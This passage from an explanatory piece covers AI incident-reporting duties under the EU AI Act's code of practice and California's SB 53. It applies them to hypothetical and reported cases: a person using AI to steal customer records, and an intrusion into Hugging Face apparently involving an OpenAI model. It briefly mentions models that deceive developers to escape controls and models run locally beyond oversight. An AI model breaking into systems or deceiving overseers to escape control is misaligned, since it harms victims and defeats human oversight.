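Existing laws give regulators some information about AI incidents but do little for victims. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for the companies that sign it. A first report is due within two days if a model's involvement led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Both periods begin when the company learns that its model was involved.

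California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

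Tom's theft of 40,000 customer records would fall far below the threshold in California's SB 53. It might count as a serious breach under the European code, depending on how regulators read "serious" and whether the provider found out. The Hugging Face intrusion killed nobody, so it would probably fall under SB 53 only if regulators applied a separate clause about models that deceive their developers to escape controls. Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires a developer to notify the organisation its model broke into.

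State prosecutors have used older powers. Axios reports that in August 2026 the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. Those requests concerned an incident that OpenAI had already made public, and they would not have uncovered one that nobody had noticed.

These duties all fall on companies that know, or could find out, what their models did, so they don't cover open-weight models that people run themselves. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that in April 2026 one such model, GLM-5.1, scored higher than Claude 4.6 on a test of finding software flaws, so attackers who avoid hosted models no longer lose much ability. If Tom runs GLM-5.1 on a computer in his flat, the retailer's planted string goes no further than that computer, and the police would have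 to find and seize it before he wiped the disk.
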